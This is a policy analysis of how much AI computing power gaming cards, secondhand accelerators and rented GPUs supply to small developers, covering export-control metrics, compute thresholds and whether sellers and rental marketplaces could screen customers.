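# Gaming, Secondhand and Rented GPUs as Compute for Small AI Developers: Capacity and Customer Screening

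## What is ungated compute, and how is it measured?

Ungated compute is computing power that a person can get without anyone checking who they are or what they want it for. In AI, "compute" means the processing work needed to build and run models. Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video game graphics. The largest AI companies need so many GPUs that they could hardly get them unnoticed. A small developer, such as one person, a start-up or a university group, may need anything from one to a few hundred, and can get them in several ways that involve much less paperwork.

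Policymakers need to know how much computing power gaming cards, secondhand chips and rented machines supply, and what a small developer could do with it. They also need to know whether the people who sell and broker these machines could screen their customers, as banks do under "know-your-customer" (KYC) rules. Screening isn't worth doing if the capacity is trivial. If the capacity is large but millions of people hold it, screening may be desirable and still not work.

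### Who could check the customer, and when

The conventional choice for a developer without hardware is to rent GPUs over the internet from a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The company can check the customer when the account opens and again when the customer asks for more GPUs. It can also check at any later time, because the GPUs stay in its data centre and it can switch them off. Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, can do the same.

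The developer could instead buy a gaming card, a GPU that manufacturers sell to consumers for their PCs. The example used below is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090. The shop's natural opportunity to screen the buyer is at the time of sale. If the buyer pays by bank card, the shop learns a name, but it has no particular reason to ask what the GPU is for, and most buyers would truthfully answer "games". After the sale, the shop can't track the GPU, and the buyer may later resell it to a stranger.

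Used data-centre accelerators are a third option. These are server chips, such as Nvidia's A100 or H100, that reach the secondhand market when a company or university replaces its equipment. A broker, refurbisher or auction site could check the buyer at the time of sale. Sellers of former cryptocurrency-mining machines, which usually contain several gaming cards, also have only that one opportunity to check the buyer. The seller may be a firm clearing a warehouse or a hobbyist with one machine.

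Lastly, the developer could rent another person's machine through a rental marketplace, which matches GPU owners (hosts) with people who pay to use their GPUs (renters). Vast.ai, one such marketplace, has advertised the card at $0.06 to $2.00 an hour on its page *RTX 4090*. A marketplace can check a renter at sign-up, before each rental or while a job is running. In principle the host could also check the renter, although a host with one spare card at home has little capacity to do so.

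A seller can check the buyer only at the time of sale, while a rental provider has a continuing relationship with the customer and can cut off access. Whether compute is gated depends on the transaction, not the chip. An H100 is gated when a cloud company verifies the customer before providing access, but the same chip is ungated when a broker ships it to anyone who pays. Gating is also a matter of degree. A payment record is not customer screening, because nobody reviews it before handing over the goods, but it may still help an investigator later.

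### What a GPU does

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. To produce an output, the computer multiplies the input by these numbers, adds up the products, passes the sums to the next layer of the network and repeats. The basic step, called a "multiply-accumulate", multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A language model can need billions of these steps for each word it produces. Most of them do not depend on one another's results, so GPUs, which were designed to colour pixels and can do thousands of steps at once, suit AI better than chips that do a few steps very quickly.

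Developers use GPUs to pretrain, fine-tune and run models. Pretraining means training a model from scratch on a very large body of data. For a language model, the computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller body of data, for instance to make it good at legal drafting. Running a model, called inference, means using it to answer requests while its parameters stay fixed.

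These jobs require vastly different amounts of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, describes fine-tuning and similar enhancements as far less compute-intensive than pretraining. Answering a single request with a finished model takes even less compute, although a company that serves hundreds of millions of users can end up using more to run a model than it used to train it. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so a small developer can skip pretraining and start from a model that a much richer company has trained.

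### Speed, memory and interconnect

Three properties decide how useful a card is for this work. The table compares them for the RTX 4090 and the H100, a data-centre chip also from 2022. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's product page, and the RTX 4090 figures come from its paper on the Ada GPU architecture. The speeds are without sparsity, a feature explained below.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 (SXM version) |
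|---|---|---|
| Speed, 8-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 661 | 1,979 |
| Speed, 16-bit numbers with 32-bit totals (trillion operations a second) | 165 | 989 |
| GPU memory | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Fastest link to other GPUs | PCIe Gen 4, about 64 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |

Speed is the number of operations the chip can perform each second. Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise, but the chip can multiply them faster. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers but keeps the running totals in 32 bits so that rounding errors do not accumulate. In that mode the H100 is about six times as fast as the gaming card, but with 8-bit numbers it is only three times as fast.

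A developer can partly make up for low speed by waiting longer, but too little memory is harder to work around. The card has to hold the model's parameters while it works, and in training it has to hold much other data too. If the data does not fit, the developer must split the model over several cards or keep moving parts of it in and out, which is slow. Bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, matters most in running a language model, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each new piece of text. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and runs models better only because it has more and better memory.

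Interconnect is the link over which GPUs exchange data while they work on one job. When several cards train one model together, each calculates its own corrections to the parameters, and the cards must combine these before the next step. A slow link can leave their arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. The H100 has a dedicated link, NVLink, that runs at 900 gigabytes a second. The RTX 4090 has only PCIe, the ordinary slot in a PC, at 64 gigabytes a second, which is half the rate of the H100's own PCIe connection. NVLink is about fourteen times as fast as the 4090's link, a much larger gap than the one between the two cards in processing speed or memory. On many jobs, ten gaming cards therefore do less than ten times the work of one, and how much less depends on the job.

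### FLOP and TPP

Two units come up constantly in this area, one for the size of a job and one for the power of a chip.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. By convention, a multiply-accumulate counts as two, a multiplication and an addition. A training run's size is the total number of FLOP it took. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP *per second*, and one teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's performance the car's speed. An RTX 4090 running at its full 165 teraFLOPS for one day performs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, though real training runs get less than the full rate.

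TPP, or total processing performance, is the US export rules' measure of a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers those rules, set out the current formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and the bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. The 2 follows the same convention as above. Manufacturers already include it in their published speeds, so in practice the calculation is the datasheet speed times the bit length. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts.

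Manufacturers often quote speeds "with sparsity", a trick that lets the chip skip part of the work when enough of the parameters are zero, but the Bureau's formula uses speeds without it. For the H100, Nvidia's product page lists 3,958 teraFLOPS at 8 bits. The speed without sparsity is half that, according to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet, so the formula gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same result (989.5 × 16 = 15,832).

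Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 660.6 teraFLOPS at 8 bits without sparsity, and multiplying that by 8 gives 5,285. The hardware site Tom's Hardware lists the same figure in *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. It also lists 4,707 for the RTX 4090D, a slightly cut-down card that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules on exports to China by staying below the threshold of 4,800. Chips at or above that threshold are controlled whatever their market, while chips below it are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

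TPP is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, which is most of what a legal measure needs, but it overstates how useful gaming cards are to a small developer. An H100 has the TPP of three RTX 4090s. However, the 4090's score of 5,285 comes from modes that developers often avoid in training, and its score would be only about 2,640 in the 16-bit mode with 32-bit totals. The formula also leaves out memory and interconnect, so an H100 and an H200 have the same score.

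TPP also measures a single chip, though regulators can add it up across chips. The US remote-access rule of November 2026, which concerns data centres serving companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, applies above a total of 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s or 2,270 RTX 4090s.

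### Why laws count training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate powerful AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. Many have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a legal duty applies. The justification rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities also tend to improve, but less smoothly. In the development of GPT-3, an early large language model, arithmetic scores stayed near zero and then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

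*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that training compute is the best available first filter because it tracks capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper also calls it an imperfect proxy and says regulators should use it to decide which models need a closer look, but not what safeguards those models need.

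The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

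One RTX 4090 at full training speed would need about 1,900 years to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations, and an H100 would need about 320. This is partly deliberate, and supporters of thresholds count it as an advantage that they leave small companies, academics and individual researchers alone. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does cover smaller firms as compute gets cheaper, but a hobbyist with a gaming card is still far below this one.

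The harder problem for thresholds is that a small developer may not need much compute to build a capable or dangerous model. Better algorithms continue to reduce the compute needed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that, for language models, algorithmic improvements were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Some specialised models also need little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. To account for such cases, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

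Fine-tuning lets a developer build on compute that someone else paid for. Meta used more than 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. A developer who downloads and adapts such a model starts with the capabilities it gained in pretraining and adds comparatively little compute. The EU counts compute cumulatively, so the model's total still includes the original training. But the developer's own GPU purchases or rentals would look modest, and a seller or broker who judged customers by order size would see nothing unusual.

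## How much AI computing power is there in gaming graphics cards?

On paper, the world's gaming cards with at least 16 GB of memory probably have about as much computing power as 3.5 million H100s, though anything from just under one million to 12 million is defensible. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI accelerators equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Gaming cards are therefore a substantial reserve of computing power, but only a tiny fraction of them could ever work together on one training run.

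### Counting the cards

The estimate, in H100-equivalents, multiplies the number of cards by the share with enough memory and by the speed of a typical card relative to an H100. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates relative speed by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (without sparsity) by the H100's. By that measure, an RTX 4090 is equivalent to a third of an H100.

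Jon Peddie, whose firm tracks sales of graphics boards for desktop PCs, is the main source for the number of cards. The firm reports 44.8 million boards for 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Its figure for the second quarter of 2026 is 12.5 million, 10% more than the first (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), which brings the first nine months of 2026 to about 35 million. For 2024, the firm's figures are 8.7 million for the first quarter and 9.5 million for the second (TechPowerUp, 2024), and 8.1 million for the third (GFreeman, 2024, *JPR*). If the fourth quarter was similar, 2024 adds another 35 million.

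The total since January 2024 is about 115 million cards. Using this as the current stock leaves out older cards that still work and counts newer ones that have broken, but these errors partly cancel. The total also leaves out gaming laptops.

The 16 GB cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but 16 GB is the memory needed just to store a model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, at 16 bits per parameter. The best evidence on how much memory gamers' cards have is the monthly hardware survey by Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, but the survey has been erratic. For July 2026, TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) gives 36% of users with 16 GB or more. For November, HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) lists 17.07% with 16 GB and 2.32% with 24 GB, about 19% together.

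Real purchases can't explain that drop. The 8 GB share rose from 25.32% in July (tbreak, *Steam Hardware Survey*, 2026) to 35.01% in November. About a tenth of Steam's users would have had to move to 8 GB in those four months, when few people had reason to downgrade. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks the swings look more like a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. HotHardware had already suspected a quirk in the July figures, because older and cheaper cards dominate the list of individual models. One possible cause is that the survey doesn't separate graphics cards from integrated graphics, as Jon Peddie Research's *Surprise Steam says more gamers use Nvidia than AMD* notes. Integrated graphics use the PC's ordinary memory, so they can appear to have a lot.

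The central estimate uses 20%, close to the November result, and the high estimate uses July's 36%. The low estimate uses 10%. This starts from the 6.8% that TechRadar gives for 16 GB cards in August 2025 and adds an allowance for larger cards and a year of sales.

Speed per card is also an assumption. Most 16 GB cards are mid-range models, much slower than an RTX 4090, so the central estimate is 0.15 of an H100 per card, a little under half a 4090. The low and high estimates are about a quarter and two-thirds of a 4090.

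| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in use | 100 million | 115 million | 150 million |
| Share with 16 GB or more | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| Speed per card, in H100s | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 0.8 million | 3.5 million | 11.9 million |

The memory share is the least certain input. Its high value is 3.6 times its low value, and the survey figure it is based on changed by nearly a factor of two in four months. The true total is more likely to be near the middle of the range than at either end, because the ends assume that all three inputs are too high or all three are too low.

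Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that data-centre chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those H100-equivalents were operating. The estimate covers only dedicated AI accelerators, so it includes no gaming cards. The central estimate for gaming cards is about a sixth of the 20 million sold. The fraction must be smaller today, because the Epoch AI figure is a year old and data-centre sales have since grown much faster than gaming sales.

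Counting in 8-bit operations also overstates gaming cards' training performance, since an RTX 4090 is only a sixth as fast as an H100 in the usual training mode. If other gaming cards' performance relative to an H100 drops as much in that mode, the central estimate falls to about 1.7 million.

Under the central assumptions, all the gaming cards with enough memory sold in 2025 came to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's computing capacity grew by about the same amount that year, from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

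### Why so little of it is available for training

The central estimate is about 23 million cards, spread across nearly as many homes. By contrast, five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's data-centre AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A hyperscaler can decide internally to put tens of thousands of its chips on one job, but anyone who wanted to use the gaming cards would have to persuade or pay millions of people.

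Those people also use their cards. A gaming PC is typically busy in the evening and switched off at night, and its owner pays for the electricity if it stays on. If one owner in a hundred offered a card for eight hours a day, the 3.5 million H100-equivalents would provide only as much computing as about 11,500 H100s running continuously. That would still be a lot for a small developer, but the participation rate is only an illustration.

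Limited memory and slow home internet reduce the usable amount further. A card with 16 GB can't hold a large model, so many cards would have to split one between them and exchange data constantly. If each machine sent a correction for every parameter at every training step, it would send 16 GB per step for the eight-billion-parameter model above. That would take 21 minutes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, and about 0.04 seconds over the H100's NVLink. Researchers have found ways to exchange data less often, but software can't make a home connection as fast as the links inside a data centre.

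None of this matters much to a developer who needs only one to eight cards, since they can buy the cards, put them in one room and run them all day. The size of the world's stock helps them mainly by making cards easy to find, new or used.

### A gaming card beside an accelerator

Nvidia's top gaming card is still the RTX 5090, released in January 2025. The company has apparently cancelled an improved "Super" version of that generation, and Judd mentions a possible delay to the next generation. The table compares the RTX 5090 with the B200, a data-centre accelerator from the same generation, Blackwell. Nvidia is already promoting the B200's successor, Vera Rubin. The technical figures are from Nvidia's published specifications, again without sparsity.

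| | RTX 5090 | B200 | B200 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 at launch | $30,000–40,000 | 15–20 times dearer |
| Speed, 8-bit (trillion operations a second) | 838 | 4,500 | 5 times |
| Speed, 16-bit with 32-bit totals | 210 | 2,250 | 11 times |
| GPU memory | 32 GB | 180 GB | 6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s | 4 times |
| Fastest link to other GPUs | PCIe Gen 5, 128 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s | 14 times |

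The accelerator's price is the range that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave for a Blackwell chip in 2024, though large customers negotiate their own terms. If the accelerator costs $35,000, the gaming card offers about three times as many 8-bit operations per dollar. In the 16-bit training mode, it offers only about 1.6 times as many, and it would lose that advantage if its price rose to $3,300. The gaming card also provides more memory for the money, with 16 GB per $1,000 compared with about 5 GB for the accelerator.

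A gaming card is good value for a job that fits on one card, but steadily worse value as the job grows. A buyer who needs 180 GB of memory must link six RTX 5090s over a connection one-fourteenth as fast as the accelerator's, and also buy a machine that can house, power and cool them.

### Supply and prices in 2026

AI data centres are buying up the capacity to make the memory chips that gaming cards use. Board makers therefore pay more for memory, and part of the increase is passed on in retail prices. Shipments normally recover in the third quarter, with average growth of 13.6% over ten years, but in 2026 they fell by 9.9%. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, blames memory and component costs, and adds that many gamers had bought early to avoid further price increases.

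Second-quarter sales fit that explanation. Shipments of desktop graphics cards reached a four-year high of 12.5 million, and Nvidia had 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Sales of expensive boards jumped even as prices rose. Peddie suggested that buyers feared still higher prices, partly because of the war in Iran.

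Before the worst of this, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) valued the 12.0 million boards of the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion, an average of about $730 each. That average covers both cheap cards and ones that cost several times as much.

Peddie now expects shipments to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, a decline of 9.1% a year from 2025. One quarter earlier, the firm had forecast a decline of only 2.5% a year to 2030, with 193 million boards in use by then. Such a large revision suggests treating both forecasts with caution. Peddie also warns that manufacturers may stop increasing memory with each new generation of cards, or raise prices to cover the extra memory. This could matter more for AI use than the number of cards sold, because most gaming cards are short of memory.

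Nvidia has less commercial reason than before to protect the gaming market. In its latest quarter, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centres. Gaming and everything else brought in $8.2 billion, or 7%. The growth rates in the same results imply that this share was about 10% a year earlier. Revenue outside data centres grew from roughly $5.8 billion over that year, but data-centre revenue grew much faster.

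At the prices in the table above, a B200 costs about $190 per gigabyte of memory and an RTX 5090 about $60. The cards use different kinds of memory, but the same few manufacturers make both and can shift capacity between them. During the shortage, a small developer buying a gaming card is therefore competing indirectly with the largest AI companies for memory.

### Could someone stockpile gaming cards?

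The most thorough study of gaming cards as a substitute for accelerators concerns China. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 and what they could do with them. The question arose because US export rules largely exempt such cards. IAPS reviewed the technical literature, interviewed specialists in distributed computing, and simulated three scenarios.

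In the baseline scenario, the buyers import cards legally and limit their purchases to avoid provoking tighter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip making largely worked and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same. In the "massive investment" scenario, the buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS called this implausible, because the US government would probably react to imports on that scale, and used it as an upper bound. In the "improved enforcement" scenario, legal access shrinks and the buyers have to rely on smuggling for some of their cards.

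IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by roughly a factor of three. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. However, IAPS expected data-centre GPUs to train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and about five times faster by 2035.

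A gaming card at a tenth of the price and a third of the speed does over three times as much training per dollar. At a fifth of the speed, it does twice as much, if the price ratio holds. So the growing speed penalty reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. This comparison counts only the price of the GPUs, though. Doing the same work on slower cards also takes more servers, network equipment, floor space and electricity, and engineers have to make it all run together.

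IAPS thought the engineering problems were manageable. They included driver software, the cards' physical shape and a lack of support, since Nvidia's driver licence prohibits using these cards in data centres. IAPS also expected the gap to widen for commercial reasons. A manufacturer loses money if companies buy its cheap cards instead of its expensive ones, and Nvidia had already limited the AI performance of some gaming models.

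A stockpile was forecast to be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute that IAPS expected for GPT-5. It would still not be enough to keep up with the frontier, and would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as AI chips made in China. Whether anyone would build one depended mainly on the supply of those chips, and also on smuggling and access to foreign cloud services.

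Nobody publishes a count of gaming cards in Chinese data centres, so the forecast is hard to check directly, but events have strengthened its main conclusion. In 2024 IAPS wrote that developers typically trained leading models on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs. By the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. A stockpile of one million RTX 4090s would equal about 330,000 H100s, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, long before the five years were up.

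The motive for wiring together gaming cards has also weakened, because a buyer who can get an Nvidia H200 has much less reason to do it. In January 2026 the US government reopened a route for selling H200s to China under licence, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes. Chinese companies already had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The million RTX 4090s would have added less than 30% to the 2025 total. However, policy on H200 sales could change again, and the price advantage that IAPS found predates the memory shortage.

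Unlike the stockpiler in the IAPS study, a small developer doesn't need to match the frontier. It needs dozens of cards at most, too few for a customs service to notice. The study's technical findings are the useful ones for such a developer. It found that gaming cards can do serious AI work, though they train large models several times more slowly than data-centre GPUs.

### Cards rebuilt with more memory

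Some Chinese workshops get around the memory limit by modifying the cards. IAPS cites news reports of workshops that upgrade gaming cards' memory chips for AI use or change the cards' shape to suit a data centre, and of resellers that stockpile such cards. The best-known conversion increases an RTX 4090's memory from 24 GB to 48 GB. The workshop moves the processor to a new circuit board with room for more memory chips, and usually fits a slimmer cooler so that several cards can sit side by side in a server.

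At 16 bits per parameter, the converted card can hold a model of almost 24 billion parameters, compared with about 12 billion for the original. Its processor is no faster and it still connects to other cards over PCIe, so the conversion helps most with jobs that almost fit on one unconverted card. There is no reliable count of these cards. They don't add to the stock estimate above, because each began as an ordinary gaming card, but they make part of that stock more useful than its original specifications suggest. The conversion doesn't change a card's TPP, because that measure doesn't include memory.

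## What do data centres and former mining farms put on the secondhand market?

Data centres mostly put A100s and older V100s on the secondhand market, with a smaller number of H100s. Nobody publishes a count, but the total in 2026 was probably between 50,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents, at most about 3% of what chip companies sold new in 2025. Former Ethereum miners released far more chips, roughly 15 million in 2022, but most were gaming cards with 8 GB of memory or less, in machines that are nearly useless for training.

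### From the first owner to the next

A used accelerator usually starts in the data centre of a hyperscaler, a neocloud or a large company. When the operator replaces it, an IT asset disposition firm typically buys the whole server, wipes the disks, tests the parts and sells them on. The next owner may also be a dealer, such as Alta Technologies, which inspects used Nvidia servers and sells them with a warranty, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Refurbished H100s fetch 15 to 25 percentage points more than those sold as is, so a dealer who can test them makes money. The final buyers are mostly neoclouds, followed by smaller companies, research institutions and firms in countries where new chips are hard to get.

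A dealer's warranty often covers only the first buyer. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) quotes two dealers, ServerMonkey and Alta, whose warranties can't be transferred. A dealer therefore has a commercial reason to record who bought a machine, but no reason to track it after the sale.

Small deals often bypass dealers, and some of the hardware on the secondhand market is new stock that its owner didn't need. In December 2025, for example, a Reddit user offered three unused, still-boxed H100s for $18,000 each.

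Trading venues for large lots are beginning to appear. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that Compute Exchange, which already arranged long-term GPU rentals, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs on 17 July 2026. A buyer submits a request, Compute Exchange matches it with suppliers, and its staff help with sourcing, shipping and closing the deal. Requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, too many for most small developers. Small developers are more likely to find these GPUs later, on eBay, through a refurbisher, or as rented capacity at a neocloud that bought them.

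Nodestream (2026), a division of the mining company Blockware, launched a similar venue in August and calls it "verified". Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* also advertises verified counterparties. Verification is probably meant to protect traders from buyers who don't pay and sellers who don't have the goods, but it also establishes who the buyer is.

### Which chips appear, and which don't

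The V100 dates from 2017 and the A100 from 2020, so the first owners of both have had time to resell them. In early 2026, RawCompute, an Indian seller, rated its supply of refurbished V100s as excellent and of A100s as good, and said that H100s and H200s were rarely available. In the United States, Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) describes H100 systems from 2024 already reaching brokers. Both companies are sellers, and each describes its own part of the market.

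Some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also reached resellers in early 2026. They came mainly from cancelled orders and reassigned short leases, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), so they were surplus stock rather than retired equipment.

Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the computing power in AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. Google's and Amazon's chips hardly appear on the secondhand market because the companies design them for their own data centres and rent out access. Google has begun to sell some directly, but those are too new to be secondhand.

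The largest known lot was listed on eBay in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports that a dealer called Core 4 Solutions asked $59.7 million for 300 racks holding 9,600 A100s. Those A100s are equivalent to about 3,000 H100s. It isn't known whether the lot sold.

### What a buyer needs besides the chip

Nvidia sells the A100 and H100 in two forms. The PCIe version is a card that fits a standard slot, but it has no fan and relies on a server to blow air through it. The SXM version is a module that plugs into a special Nvidia board, usually with seven others. It is faster, and NVLink connects all eight modules, but a single module won't run without the board. IntuitionLabs cites a commenter who put the price of SXM A100s as low as $2,500 because most people can't use them.

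Dealers prefer to sell GPUs in groups of eight. In *Buy Used A100 80G For less*, Exit Technologies takes orders only in multiples of eight, with or without the server. In Barkr's early transaction data, eight-GPU servers sell about four times faster than single PCIe cards.

A buyer of such a server needs a dedicated circuit and a room where neither the noise nor the heat matters. The specification of Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-420GP-TNAR+-US*, which holds eight A100s, lists two processors, four 3,000-watt power supplies and four heavy-duty fans in a case 90 cm deep. The GPUs alone can draw 3,200 watts, while an ordinary American wall socket supplies at most 1,800.

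In *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster*, the dealer Core 4 Solutions asks $2.6 million for 240 A100s with 30 servers, network switches, cables and a liquid-cooling unit, or about $10,800 per GPU. Compute Exchange gives a range of $7,000 to $9,500 for the same GPU alone, so the other equipment in this listing adds perhaps $1,300 to $3,800 per GPU, excluding any building work.

Buyers also take on the risk of failure. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 GPU failures in 54 days. Philpot calculates an annual failure rate of about 9% from this, though the 148 failures alone work out to about 6% a year. At 6%, the owner of an eight-GPU server would expect roughly one failure every two years. Heavily used older chips may fail more often.

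### Prices in 2026

Almost every public price is an asking price or a dealer's estimate. The ranges below for Compute Exchange come from supplier quotes and broker data that IntuitionLabs collected for the third quarter of 2026.

| Chip | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | $600–1,200 | Forum posts, March to August 2026 |
| A100, 40 GB | $2,000–4,000 | Forum report of eBay prices, August 2026 |
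| A100, 40 GB, refurbished | $7,800 | Lowest dealer listing in Philpot, early 2026 |
| A100, 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange, indicative |
| A100, 80 GB, PCIe | $18,900 | Highest dealer listing in Philpot, early 2026 |
| H100, PCIe | $16,000–20,000 | Compute Exchange, indicative |
| H100, SXM | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange, indicative |
| Server with eight H100s | $150,000–180,000 | Philpot's estimate, early 2026 |

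The A100 prices differ by a factor of nine. Memory, form, condition and warranty explain part of that, and some sellers' optimism probably explains the rest. The H100 figures are also inconsistent. Philpot's server price works out at about $19,000 to $22,000 per GPU, including the server, which is below Compute Exchange's range for most bare modules. HOBI, a disposal firm that buys such equipment, gives $15,000 to $20,000 in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. Barkr estimates $25,000 to $30,000. Firms that buy used chips have an interest in low estimates, while Barkr sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as security.

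There is no public record of completed sales that would show what used A100s sell for. IntuitionLabs tried to retrieve eBay's sold listings, but eBay's site blocked the attempt. The closest evidence comes from Barkr. Its price index mixes public listings with its own transaction data, and the company states that A100s "continue to transact at $10,000 to $15,000". That is well above what hobbyists report paying, perhaps because Barkr deals in larger and better-documented lots.

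The cheaper cards in the table are the most relevant to small developers. A 40 GB A100 at $4,000 costs twice the launch price of an RTX 5090, but it has 25% more memory and, according to Nvidia's specifications, is about 50% faster in the usual 16-bit training mode.

### Why older chips held their value

H100 prices rose, although most people in the trade expected in 2025 that they would fall once the faster Blackwell chips arrived in volume. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains why. Companies began running open-weight models and AI agents on a scale that used up the spare capacity. In January 2026 memory prices jumped, with contract prices for one common type of server memory heading for five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts. Some operators postponed new data centres as a result, so some of the expected new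 computing power didn't arrive.

By March, one-year rental contracts for H100s were almost 40% more expensive than in October 2025. Customers whose H100 contracts expired were renewing them, some at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. These renewals also kept H100s off the secondhand market, because an operator with a paying customer has no reason to sell the machine.

Resale prices rose too. Barkr's index, which starts at 100 in July 2024 and adjusts for the mix of models, reached a record 118.2 in March 2026. In September, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026) reported that B200s were selling for more than at launch and that older cards were still in strong demand. The steepest rise was in China, where the price of A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling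 crackdown*).

The evidence for A100s outside China is weaker. PC Server & Parts, a reseller, told customers in its 2026 buying guide that prices were trending down, and Philpot expected A100s to lose another 10–15% during the year. Resellers have an incentive to say it is a good time to buy, but it is still safer to say that A100 prices held up than that they rose.

### Could a glut still come?

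Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, makes the case for a collapse in *AI Chip Lifespans* on the CITP Blog. Nvidia defends long chip lifetimes by arguing that older chips pass down to less demanding users, from training to running models to general computing. Kshirsagar replies that this works only if there are enough of those users and each wave of old chips sells before the next one arrives. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year. The market for old ones was a small fraction of that, and the people who could house a used H100 were largely the same people who had H100s to sell.

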